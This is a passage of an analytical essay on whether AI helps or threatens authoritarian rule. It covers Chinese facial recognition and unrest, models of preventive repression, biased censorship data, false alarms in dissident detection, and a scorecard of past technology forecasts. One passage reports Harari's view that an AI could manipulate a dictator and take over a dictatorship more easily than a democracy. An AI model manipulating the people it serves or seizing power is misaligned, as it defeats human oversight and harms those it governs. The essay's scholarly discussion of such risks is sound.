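The political scientist Henry Farrell disputed the argument about efficiency in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), restating a reply he had published with Abe Newman and Jeremy Wallace in Foreign Affairs the year before. Dictators struggle to get good data because officials falsify figures that affect their careers. *Juking the stats*, Wallace's earlier article on China, explains that national leaders use economic statistics to monitor local officials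 with little effort, which gives those officials a reason to manipulate the statistics. A program that learns from false reports will repeat the falsehoods, and its mistakes will last longer where few people can criticise them openly.

Farrell's objection is strong for data on harvests, growth and public opinion, but weaker for some of Harari's examples. A local official has no obvious reason to falsify a DNA sequence. If centralised data gives dictatorships an advantage anywhere, it will probably be in fields such as medicine, where the data has little effect on anyone's promotion.

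Dictators also make bad decisions for reasons other than poor data. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power worse for a ruler, so he comes to prefer loyal advisers to competent ones. Better-informed subordinates then cannot stop a disastrous policy. A ruler who ignores well-informed ministers could also ignore accurate advice from an AI system.

Harari later became less sure that AI would help dictators. In 2018 he had written that AI would probably always obey its human masters. In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he said dictatorships were far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, but a dictator has few such rivals. In a talk, Harari said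 the only thing missing for such a takeover was enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. According to Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of his 2024 book *Nexus*, he now considers AI a mixed blessing for totalitarian rulers, because a system powerful enough to watch everyone could also act against the ruler.

The two positions are compatible, since AI could protect a dictator from the public while leaving him vulnerable to the AI itself or to whoever runs it.

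### Facial recognition and unrest in China

China's police bought facial recognition software on a large scale in the 2010s, which let researchers test whether AI reduces unrest. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies.

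When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, the agencies' software purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer police, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Prefectures with a lot of software had often had a lot of unrest, so a simple comparison would make the software look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues instead estimated when conditions favoured unrest in each prefecture, using 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and wind speed, and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. They then compared how much unrest such conditions produced in prefectures with more software and in those with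 less.

| What the security agencies had bought | Effect of one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition software | Cut the effect of unrest-friendly weather by a quarter |
| Software and cameras together | Cut it by half |
| Cameras alone | No clear reduction |

Software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference either. This suggests that the police software itself mattered, and not just that modern, well-run local governments have less unrest.

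The result has limits. Unlike the weather, the purchases did not vary by chance, and in two of the four versions of the main estimate the effect is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, though the pattern was similar for each kind. The data end before the nationwide protests of November 2022. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability.

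They also found that police contracts helped companies innovate. Within two years of a first contract from a security agency in an area with unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49 percent. Many were for commercial customers, and the companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry the state's demand for control paid for innovation and probably supplied some of the data for it, whereas Shultz had assumed that political control would hold innovation back.

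### When technology helps both sides

Facial recognition mostly helps the police, but phones and social networks also help the government's opponents. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) model technology that helps both sides. Their model covers *preventive repression*, in which governments watch, censor and arrest people to keep opponents from organising.

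The government chooses how much effort to put into prevention, and an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising. If *S* is the chance that the government stops the group at the start, and *G* is the chance that a group which does organise brings the government down, then

chance that the government falls = (1 − *S*) × *G*

Better technology makes both kinds of effort easier. The government does more prevention, both because it is easier and because the government expects a more active opposition. The opposition has conflicting incentives, since organising is easier but more likely to fail at the start. *S* therefore always rises, while *G* and the chance that the government falls may increase or decrease.

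In a simple version of the model, *S* is the government's effort, *G* is the opposition's, and holding power is worth 1. Effort reduces each side's payoff by half of *c* times the effort squared, where each side has its own *c*. The government's best choice is then *S* = *G* / *c*, and the opposition's is *G* = (1 − *S*) / *c*.

| Technology | Government's *c* | Opposition's *c* | *S* | *G* | Chance that the government falls |
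|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 2 | 2 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| New, helps both equally | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| New, helps mainly the opposition | 1.8 | 1 | 36% | 64% | 41% |
| New, helps only the government | 1 | 2 | 33% | 33% | 22% |

All three new technologies lead to more preventive repression, but one of them makes the government less secure. A technology that helps both sides equally makes the ruler safer, but it also raises the cost of repression from 0.04 to 0.125, which slightly outweighs the gain in safety, so this ruler would rather do without it. Dragu and Lupu conclude that rulers will always want to block a technology that helps only their opponents, and that the most secure governments are those able to ban some technologies while allowing others.

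Under this model, a fall in violence may also mean that repression has become more effective, because if prevention works, there are no crowds to shoot at. The most extreme case of prevention is Xinjiang, where, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, the Chinese state monitors the Uyghur population with biometric records, phone tracking and AI that assigns people risk scores.

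### How repression spoils the data

Dragu and Lupu assume that better technology makes prevention easier. The political scientist Eddie Yang doubts that this holds for AI in the most repressive states. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes his summary of what he calls the "digital dictator's dilemma". Others had used that phrase for the choice between admitting and restricting technology, but Yang's problem is closer to Wintrobe's. People who fear punishment do not write what they think, so a program trained on their posts has few examples of dissent to learn from and later fails to recognise it.

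According to Farrell, Yang tested this on 10 million posts from the Chinese network Weibo, using a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. The model censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression, and did even worse in a crisis, when people start to say what they had been hiding. Training it on more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. Open societies thus supply examples of the dissent that people in a dictatorship are afraid to post.

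The spoiled data also affects AI abroad. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and the government-backed encyclopedia Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia.

The Twitter result suggests that the censors' weakness may shrink. Large language models are trained on text from around the world, including open criticism of the Communist Party, so a company that builds a censor on one has many more examples of dissent than Weibo offers. However, in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Law (2026) argues that foreign posts are only partly useful, because people inside China use puns and code words that rarely appear abroad. Law cites simulations in which outside data did not make up for the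 gaps in domestic data.

Law's examples show that automated censorship works when censors know which words to look for. In September 2025 a live microphone at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging service WeChat then sent a colleague a private joke about "immortality", which never arrived. But when protesters against China's Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, software had no words to find. Companies still have people judge ambiguous cases after AI has done the first scan.

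It is also unclear whether AI has made control cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. Law has an obvious interest in hopeful conclusions, but the uncertainty still matters because Dragu and Lupu's model depends on falling costs.

The party can probably survive bad data and a mediocre censorship program, because it has already survived on poor information for decades. A reader who commented on Farrell's post noted that the party has governed since 1949 with the help of informants and local officials' reports.

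### Searching a billion people

A program that looks for dissidents gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the *calibration dilemma* in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026).

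Suppose a country of a billion people contains 10,000 protest organisers, and a program flags 99 percent of organisers but also 1 percent of everyone else. It catches 9,900 organisers and misses 100, but it also flags 9,999,900 other people. Only about one in a thousand of the roughly 10 million people on the police's list is an organiser.

They could raise the threshold or run a second test on everyone the first one flagged. The table assumes that the higher threshold catches half the organisers and flags one innocent person in 10,000, and that the second test's errors are independent of the first's.

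| Method | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged | Organisers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 99% accurate | 9,900 | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 1,011 |
| One test, higher threshold | 5,000 | 5,000 | 99,999 | 1 in 21 |
| Two tests, each 99% accurate | 9,801 | 199 | 99,999 | 1 in 11 |

The second test helps less than it seems to, because real tests tend to make the same mistakes. For example, both will flag a journalist who phones many dissidents. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people adapt, by leaving their phones at home or inventing new slang, so a program that was accurate last year may not be accurate now.

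But they go too far in concluding that better AI can't solve the problem. If a better program wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 without missing any more organisers, false alarms would fall by 99 percent. The harm from false alarms also depends on what the police do with the list. Arresting 10 million people would be a political disaster, but checking each of them for an hour would occupy about 5,000 officers for a year, which a large police state could manage.

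False alarms are also much rarer when the police start from a short list. If they screen 100,000 people who attended a banned meeting, of whom 1,000 are organisers, the same program flags 990 organisers and 990 others, so half the people it flags are organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at this kind of work and at confirming the identity of someone already under suspicion. AI can therefore help a government break up a known opposition movement even if it can't find a hidden one.

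Even a single mistake can be serious for the person flagged. Harari describes a Palestinian labourer who in 2017 posted "Good morning" with a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer. Facebook's translation software turned this into "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they found the error.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main historical example is less convincing than their arithmetic. During the pandemic, Chinese phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, protests against pandemic restrictions spread across the country, and on 7 December the government abruptly relaxed the restrictions, while also detaining some protesters. Anastasopoulos and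 Lian call such swings between strict and loose control "threshold whiplash". But officials apparently targeted the Henan depositors deliberately, so their red codes were not false alarms. The later protesters were angry about lockdowns, which an error-free app would also have enforced.

Their account of Iran is stronger evidence that surveillance has limits. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras also did not prevent the mass protests of January 2026, which the government survived by shooting people.

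Surveillance also works partly through reputation, since people who believe the state sees everything will censor themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. But *Knowing is disturbing*, a study based on a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, found that learning about digital control greatly reduced people's positive emotions. A ruler who advertises his surveillance may therefore lose goodwill even as he makes people more obedient.

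### Whether the ruler still has to guess

Harari's and Yang's arguments both concern what the ruler knows. Gehlbach and colleagues, in their model of Wintrobe's dilemma, found that what the opposition believes matters just as much. Neither side knows whether the ruler is popular, but both see a public sign, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability *q*, which is higher in a more repressive state. If both sides at first put the chance that he is popular at *p*, then after hearing cheers they put it at

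*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

Suppose *p* is 0.4 and the opposition will challenge the dictator only if it thinks the chance that he is unpopular is above 40 percent. In a mildly repressive state, where *q* is 0.2, cheers raise the estimate of his popularity to 77 percent, so the opposition stays at home and he has no dilemma. In a harsher state, where *q* is 0.8, cheers raise it only to 45 percent, and the opposition will challenge him unless he calls out the security forces. He can accept the drawbacks of calling them out, perhaps needlessly, or gamble on being popular and lose power 55 percent of the time. In the most repressive states, those drawbacks are so small that he always calls out the forces.

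A partly rigged election can help the ruler of the harsher state. Suppose he always wins when he is popular and rigs the vote so that he wins 56 percent of the time when he is not. A victory raises the opposition's estimate of the chance that he is popular to 60 percent, which is just enough to keep it at home, and his chance of surviving without the security forces rises from 45 to 76 percent. Gehlbach and colleagues found that such manipulation can lead a ruler to choose more repression, because it eases the dilemma that repression creates.

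The model does not include AI, but it suggests a limit to how much AI can do to secure a dictator. If only the ruler saw a program's estimate that he was popular, his opponents would have no reason to believe it. He would still need an election or some other public sign of his popularity that they found credible.

### Scores

A rival forecast has also returned. Truex notes in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships* that the Wall Street Journal recently ran an editorial titled "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism". Neither that title nor Harari's essay gives a date for its prediction.

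| Forecast | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harari, 2018: AI may turn centralised information into an advantage | Harari named no measure of advantage | Untestable |
| Harari, later: AI can take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy | No AI has taken over either | Untestable so far |
| Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022: machine learning is very unlikely to fix dictators' bad data | Yang found the same problem in censorship; economic data remains untested | Right so far about censorship |
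| Dragu and Lupu, 2020: better technology will bring more preventive repression | China and Iran have extended digital surveillance, but there is no agreed measure | Probably right |
| Dragu and Lupu, 2020: organised mass opposition will emerge less often, other things being equal | Large protests broke out in China in 2022 and Iran in 2026, but two cases do not give a rate | Too early to score |
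| Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026: AI will not produce an all-seeing police state | Months old, with no deadline | Too early to score |

For now, researchers can check only claims about the past. Beraja and colleagues' result would be more convincing if it also held for the years after 2020, and someone could repeat Yang's test with a current language model.

People who believe that AI makes dictatorships secure could also make a testable forecast. Between 2000 and 2017, protests unseated a little over one authoritarian regime every two years. Believers could predict that protests will unseat no more than two between 2027 and 2036. If that came true, researchers would still need to check whether the regimes that bought the most surveillance software had fallen less often than equally rich and repressive regimes that bought little.

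## The reasoning errors the cases share

Few forecasters between 1985 and 2023 named a year by which their predictions should come true. The table sorts 24 of their forecasts by type. In a *contrary* forecast, somebody predicted that the rulers would keep control or that their country would keep up. The table omits predictions about details, such as production figures and user numbers, and governments' forecasts about themselves. It also omits Eva_B's claim that China had no interest in AGI, a restraint forecast that is still open, and predictions since 2018 about AI and the security of dictatorships, most of which are too recent or too vague to score.

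| Forecast | Type | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva_B, 2023: China's draft rules will prohibit powerful models | Refusal | None | The final rules allowed them | Wrong |
| CIA analysts, 1985: problems will frustrate Soviet school computing | Backwardness | Several years | The programme collapsed by 1991 | Right |
| Shultz, 1986: closed societies will fall further behind | Backwardness | None | The Soviet lag persisted, mainly because of planning | Right, partly for the wrong reason |
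| CIA conference, 1986: a Soviet lag of five to ten years | Backwardness | 1995 | Still behind in 1991, when the state dissolved | Right as far as anyone could test it |
| CIA conference, 1986: few Soviet home computers | Backwardness | Early 1990s | They stayed rare | Right |
| Kedzie, 1995: squelching networks endangers growth | Backwardness | None | China censored the internet but expanded it, and grew | Untestable in China |
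| Toner, April 2023: data rules will leave Chinese developers short | Backwardness | None | The government weakened the rules first | Untestable |
| Eva_B, 2023: political control will keep Chinese models weak | Backwardness | None | Strong models passed the censors' tests | Wrong |
| Eva_B, 2023: China has too few chips to compete | Backwardness | None | Chips stayed scarce, but the models were only months behind | Wrong so far |
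| Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023: China is not about to surge ahead | Backwardness | None | American models still lead | Right |
| Shultz, 1986: competition may force rulers to expand liberties | Destabilisation | None | Gorbachev expanded them | Right for the Soviet Union |
| Reagan, 1989: the microchip will bring down totalitarianism | Destabilisation | None | The Soviet Union fell with few computers | Right for the wrong reason |
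| Murdoch, 1993: telecommunications threaten totalitarian regimes | Destabilisation | None | China restricted dishes and vetted channels | Untestable |
| Kedzie, 1995: networks promote democracy | Destabilisation | None | China went online and stayed authoritarian | Wrong for China |
| Clinton, 2000: controlling the internet is like nailing Jell-O to the wall | Destabilisation | None | The controls leaked but worked | Wrong |
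| Clinton, 2000: innovation brings political empowerment | Destabilisation | None | Innovation came alone | Wrong so far |
| Diamond, 2010: the internet can help closed societies mobilise | Destabilisation | None | Connections increased protest in several studies | Right about protest |
| Shirky, 2011: social media will strengthen civil society and so help democracy | Destabilisation | "Years or decades" | No general move towards democracy | Untestable |
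| Popular commentary, 2011: "Facebook revolutions" will bring Arab democracy | Destabilisation | None | Only Tunisia became a democracy, until 2021 | Wrong |
| Oettinger, 1986: Soviet science "will not be backward because it is under controlled systems" | Contrary | None | It stayed behind | Untestable |
| CIA conference, 1986: the Soviet state can contain the threat from technology | Contrary | None | It lost control before computers spread | Untestable |
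| CIA conference, 1986: no Soviet move to pluralism | Contrary | None | Contested elections in 1989 | Wrong |
| Kalathil and Boas, 2003: the internet does not necessarily threaten authoritarian rule | Contrary | None | The party governs a mostly online China | Right |
| Morozov, 2011: governments will use the internet for surveillance and propaganda | Contrary | None | Many did | Right |

The verdicts add up as follows.

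| Type | Right | Right for the wrong reason | Wrong | Untestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backwardness | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Destabilisation | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Contrary | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Overall, the forecasts were right as often as they were wrong, but those about the Soviet Union did better than the later ones. Leaving the contrary forecasts aside, all six about the Soviet Union came true, though two did so partly or wholly for the wrong reason. Of the 13 about later cases, two were right, seven were wrong and four were untestable.

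Only one of the cases is a forecast that a government would refuse a technology. It is hard to find a named person who predicted, in a given year, that dictators would keep out computers or the internet, though people often say that someone did. Most of the famous failures were predictions that a technology would weaken a government that had let it in.

Others would divide the forecasts differently. Classifying Shultz's hope for more liberty as a destabilisation forecast is generous to him, and splitting Clinton's speech into two forecasts counts his optimism twice.

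### What a ruler can do with a technology

When Clinton joked that controlling the internet in China would be like nailing Jell-O to the wall, he assumed that it would arrive there in its American form. The Chinese government altered it first, and North Korea altered the mobile phone even more. A useful question is whether a company or ministry inside the country could run the service, because the ruler could then order it to change how the service works. Nobody runs bitcoin, so a forecaster who said that China could not alter it would have been right. Similarly, Moscow could jam foreign shortwave stations but could not edit their broadcasts.

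Rulers can also ration a technology. Shultz argued that communist leaders had to choose between opening their societies and falling behind. He overlooked forms of rationing such as the locked copier room, the classroom with one printer and Cuba's expensive internet centres. A forecaster who thinks a ruler must either accept or reject a technology should first work out who could have it, where, and at what price. Sometimes no such arrangement is acceptable to the ruler, as in North Korea, where a yes-or-no forecast about public internet access was reasonable.

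Forecasters also tend to count what a ruler might lose and overlook what he might gain. Clinton did this when he discussed Shenyang, a city where state factories were closing and unpaid bonuses had set off a large protest. The local government let people vote in some elections, though the party chose the candidates. A party official said this was necessary "in order to improve social control". Clinton predicted that the official would find that the "genie of freedom" would not go back into the bottle. But the official's remark was a reason to think that a little participation would make the party safer, and the party later used online complaints for much the same purpose.

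Forecasters can identify what a regime would gain from a technology by asking which parts of the government want it. If the police, the tax office and the army are all asking for it, a forecast based only on the ruler's fears leaves out the benefits. In Myanmar before 2012, sanctions and a stagnant economy made phones worth little to the generals, so someone who looked only at the risks would have forecast their policy correctly.

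Forecasters also underestimate how much rulers learn. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that hopes for technology peaked in the early 2010s, when social media helped to oust four of the world's longest-ruling dictators. Other dictators had watched this happen too. William Dobson's book *The Dictator's Learning Curve* set out to correct a common picture of the Arab uprisings, which the Carnegie Endowment (2012) described as "tech-savvy, globalized democrats" facing "out-of-touch, dim-witted dictatorships". Protests organised on the social network VK surprised the Russian government in December 2011, and little more than two years later the network's owners were friendly to the Kremlin.

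A forecaster should therefore compare the time before the predicted event with the time the government needs to respond. Mubarak resigned less than three weeks after the first large protest, so it was fair to assume that his police would not master a new tool in time. The same assumption is not reasonable in a forecast that covers the next twenty years.

### How forecasters read the evidence

Eva_B read China's draft rules for generative AI as a ban on powerful models. But a draft is a request for comments, and officials who express a fear in public may be losing the argument inside the government, as those who feared personal computers did in the Soviet Union. The Taliban acted on their stated fear of fibre-optic internet and gave up after two days.

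A government's words are better evidence once it has accepted losses to enforce them. China had already expelled its bitcoin miners when it outlawed all cryptocurrency transactions, so anyone who believed the ban was right.

It is also easy to mistake inability for unwillingness, as with the Soviet classrooms that had no computers. The way to tell them apart is to watch what a government does when an obstacle disappears. Cuba left its new undersea cable idle, which was good evidence that unwillingness explained the delay there. The test is less clear when other obstacles remain, as they did in the Soviet Union after the West relaxed its export controls.

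Many forecasters generalised from 1989. According to the political scientist Ian Bremmer in Axios, people attributed the fall of the Iron Curtain and the Soviet Union to the power of information, along with the Tiananmen protests, although the Chinese government survived those. Amy Zegart writes in the Hoover Institution's *Decades of Being Wrong About China Should Teach Us Something* (2019) that many expected China to follow Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which became more democratic as they grew rich. She blames the habit of looking for patterns and argues that China has always been a case of its own.

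Her remedy goes too far. Most dictatorships outlast any given decade, so a forecaster who had generalised from all of them would have expected the Chinese Communist Party to survive. The mistake was to generalise from a few countries picked because their governments had changed. In October 1989 forecasters could sensibly infer from Poland and Hungary that East Germany and Czechoslovakia might follow, because all four governments had relied on Soviet troops that Gorbachev was no longer willing to send. China's government had its own army, which had just obeyed orders to shoot. Before applying a precedent, a forecaster should identify what caused the earlier result and check whether the same cause is present in the new country.

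Finally, 21 of the 24 forecasts had no usable deadline. The other three all came from the CIA's reports and were right, but they were easy forecasts, since each predicted that an existing weakness would last.

A forecast without a date can still be useful if it comes with a rate. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares the geopolitical forecaster with a structural engineer, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how quickly the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the storms. Someone who offers neither a date nor a rate should at least be able to say what would change his mind. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, Cato Unbound, 2011) suggests that both sides of a policy debate should agree in advance on what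 would make them say "I was wrong".

### Forecasts that served a purpose

Clinton was less certain a week before his famous speech of 8 March 2000, in which he said economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". On 1 March, campaigning for the same trade bill at an internet company in Virginia, he asked whether anyone knew what China would be like in 20 years and answered, "Of course we don't" (Clinton 2000, *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*).

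The prediction mattered so much because Clinton was trying to get the bill passed. He said on 8 March that most critics of the deal did not seriously question its economic benefits. They objected that China threatened its neighbours and violated human rights, and he could answer them directly by predicting that freedom would grow. But people who were not trying to pass a bill shared his hope. He quoted Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, and Ren Wanding, a Chinese dissident who had been imprisoned more than once, both of whom favoured the agreement.

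Eva_B's forecast that China was neither able nor eager to build AGI also supported the argument that nobody in America needed to race. Toner, Xiao and Ding used a similar premise to argue that regulation was safe, but their forecast was more modest, and it was right. People who oppose regulation have the opposite motive, since they gain by making China look close behind. Such motives are a reason to check a forecast more carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

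*Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) explains that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. Clinton applied the more lenient test to the claim that China's crackdown on the internet would fail. The stricter test would have required him to say what a successful crackdown would look like.

### How well experts usually forecast

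These forecasters can look less foolish when compared with others. Tetlock began the best-known study of expert forecasting in the 1980s and published it as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. According to WNYC's *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock put the number at 28,000. The difference is probably in how the answers were counted, because each question had three possible outcomes. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that an expert might have to divide ten points among three outcomes to show how likely a government was to lose power, keep its position or strengthen it.

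The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were the most accurate. Tetlock became famous for supposedly showing that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but he and his colleagues say the result did not show this. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he also said that using his book as a reason to ignore experts is a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

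The experts differed mainly in how they thought. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything *hedgehogs*, and those who combined many ideas and doubted all of them *foxes*. Hedgehogs were far more likely to call something certain or impossible, and they did worse than random guessing. Foxes did better than chance and sometimes beat the simple rule. According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, forecasters in general overestimated the probability of change and underestimated that of the status quo, and specialists did so more than educated outsiders.

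Those findings fit the failed destabilisation forecasts well. "Information undermines tyranny" is a hedgehog's idea, and it leads to predictions of change. But nobody can show that Reagan, Clinton or Eva_B forecast worse than Tetlock's experts, because they gave no probabilities. With a probability, a forecast can receive a *Brier score*:

(*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose that in 2000 three people forecast that China would hold free national elections by 2025. The one who called it certain scores 1, the one who said 50 percent scores 0.25, and the one who said 20 percent scores 0.04. If "inevitably" means 100 percent, Clinton's forecast gets close to the worst possible score, but a politician who says "inevitably" may mean a much lower probability.

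Forecasting can improve with practice. From 2011, the American intelligence agencies' research arm ran a forecasting tournament for university teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) assessed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that training, working in teams and grouping the best performers together all raised accuracy. The training taught people to begin with comparable cases. Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* gives the example of predicting whether the Egyptian government will fall, for which a forecaster should study Egypt but also ask what percentage of Middle Eastern authoritarian governments fall in a given year.

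Forecasters can predict with some skill which states will take up a dangerous technology, even over 25 years. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters which of 21 countries and other groups would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. When the outcomes were known in 2022, those who had studied nuclear weapons professionally had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others (lower is better). They also beat a forecast based only on how often such things happened. The specialists had no advantage on changes to national borders. Only 15 nuclear specialists took part across the two years, so the result at most suggests that knowing a technology and the states that want it helps more than a general theory of dictatorship would.

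Expecting little change serves forecasters well on governments but leads them to underestimate AI. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 questions whose answers are now known. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change. But the superforecasters had given only a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists 8.6 percent, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which they did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, by Steinhardt, in which specialists and superforecasters also underestimated AI. Eva_B's underestimate of Chinese models was therefore partly a common mistake,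 since most forecasters at the time underestimated all models.

### Whether people only remember the failures

The table may be biased towards failures, because it contains famous forecasts and forecasts often become famous by being wrong. LeCompte reports that the more overconfident Tetlock's experts were, the more prominent they were in the media, so the quotations that survive come disproportionately from people who overstate things. The CIA's conference report, which hardly anyone quotes, was right about most of the dull matters it covered.

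Selection probably exaggerates the failures, but it also preserves some forecasts that seemed to come true. People remember Reagan's line about the microchip partly because the Berlin Wall opened five months later. A fair count would use a complete source chosen before anyone looked at the results, such as every prediction about ten countries printed in one newspaper over five years. Until someone does that, the table shows only that well-known forecasts made after 1990 about dictators losing control mostly failed. It gives no failure rate for forecasts in general.

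Hindsight also distorts how these forecasts are judged. *Perhaps No One Lost China* (Cato Unbound, 2018) reported that a growing number of people were calling America's China policy obviously doomed from the start. Tetlock and Mellers explain that people who know how something ended exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming, and judge a decision by its result rather than the reasoning behind it. Few experts had foreseen Gorbachev's openness or the end of the Soviet Union, so in 2000 it was not foolish to think that a communist government might give way again, though it was foolish to call that inevitable.

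### Whether the forecasts are only early

Some of the destabilisation forecasts may yet come true. LeCompte lists the claim that a forecast was right but mistimed among seven defences that Tetlock's experts used to protect their reputations. The claim can still be true, and its strength can be assessed.

The 44 regimes that Kendall-Taylor and colleagues counted as falling between 2000 and 2017 can be turned into a yearly rate. If there were about 80 authoritarian regimes at any time, an assumption that only needs to be roughly right, about 3 percent of them fell each year. The ten that protests unseated come to about 0.7 percent a year. Kling, in *1984 finally has arrived*, quotes a passage in which they add that many of the 19 regimes that lost power through elections had faced mass protests beforehand. If all 19 count, the rate is about 2 percent. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula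 that turns such a yearly rate, *f*, into the chance that the event happens at least once in *T* years:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

| How the regime falls | Rate per year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest alone | 0.7% | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Protest or election | 2% | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| Any cause | 3% | 26% | 53% | 78% |

About half of all dictatorships would fall within 25 years even if technology made no difference. A forecaster who says that the internet will bring a regime down "in the end" will probably live to see it fall, but the fall won't show whether the internet contributed. To make a meaningful forecast, the forecaster has to claim that the internet makes the regime more likely to fall each year than it would otherwise be.

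Suppose that in 2000 someone thought the internet was equally likely to double a regime's yearly risk of collapse, from 3 to 6 percent, or to make no difference. The regime would have a 21 percent chance of lasting 25 years if the risk doubled and a 47 percent chance if it did not. Since the Chinese Communist Party did last, that person should now put the chance that the internet doubled the risk at 31 percent, which is a real change of mind but far from a refutation. Experts rarely change their minds that much. LeCompte reports that when their forecasts failed, hedgehogs moved 19 percent of the distance that this kind of calculation requires, and foxes 59 percent. A hedgehog would have gone from 50 to about 46 percent, and a fox to 39.

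The Chinese Communist Party was also richer and better organised than most dictatorships, so its risk of losing power was probably below average, which makes its survival even weaker evidence about the internet's effect. The record of all dictatorships is better evidence than China's alone. If the internet had greatly raised the yearly risk everywhere, regimes should have become shorter-lived. Democracy Digest reports that they have been lasting longer. Although the mix of regimes has changed, this makes it hard to argue that a large effect is still to come.

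Forecasters who have learned from these failures can still overcorrect. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with the task of telling stable dictatorships from unstable ones. The evidence for the two groups overlaps, so analysts must decide how many warning signs justify a warning. After a false alarm, critics push analysts to demand more signs, and the analysts then miss the next revolution. They respond by demanding fewer, and false alarms return. Neither change makes them better at telling the two groups apart. The secret police that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe face the same difficulty when they search for dissidents. Some of the shift from Clinton's confidence about the internet to the belief that AI will make dictators unbeatable may be an overcorrection of this kind.

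## Will authoritarian governments stop short of artificial general intelligence?

The restraint forecast is that authoritarian governments will choose not to build the most powerful AI for fear of losing control of it. Events have not yet tested it, because companies are still working towards AGI and no government has had to decide whether to stop them. The forecast's best-known advocate is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development.

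### Tegmark's argument and Musk's warning

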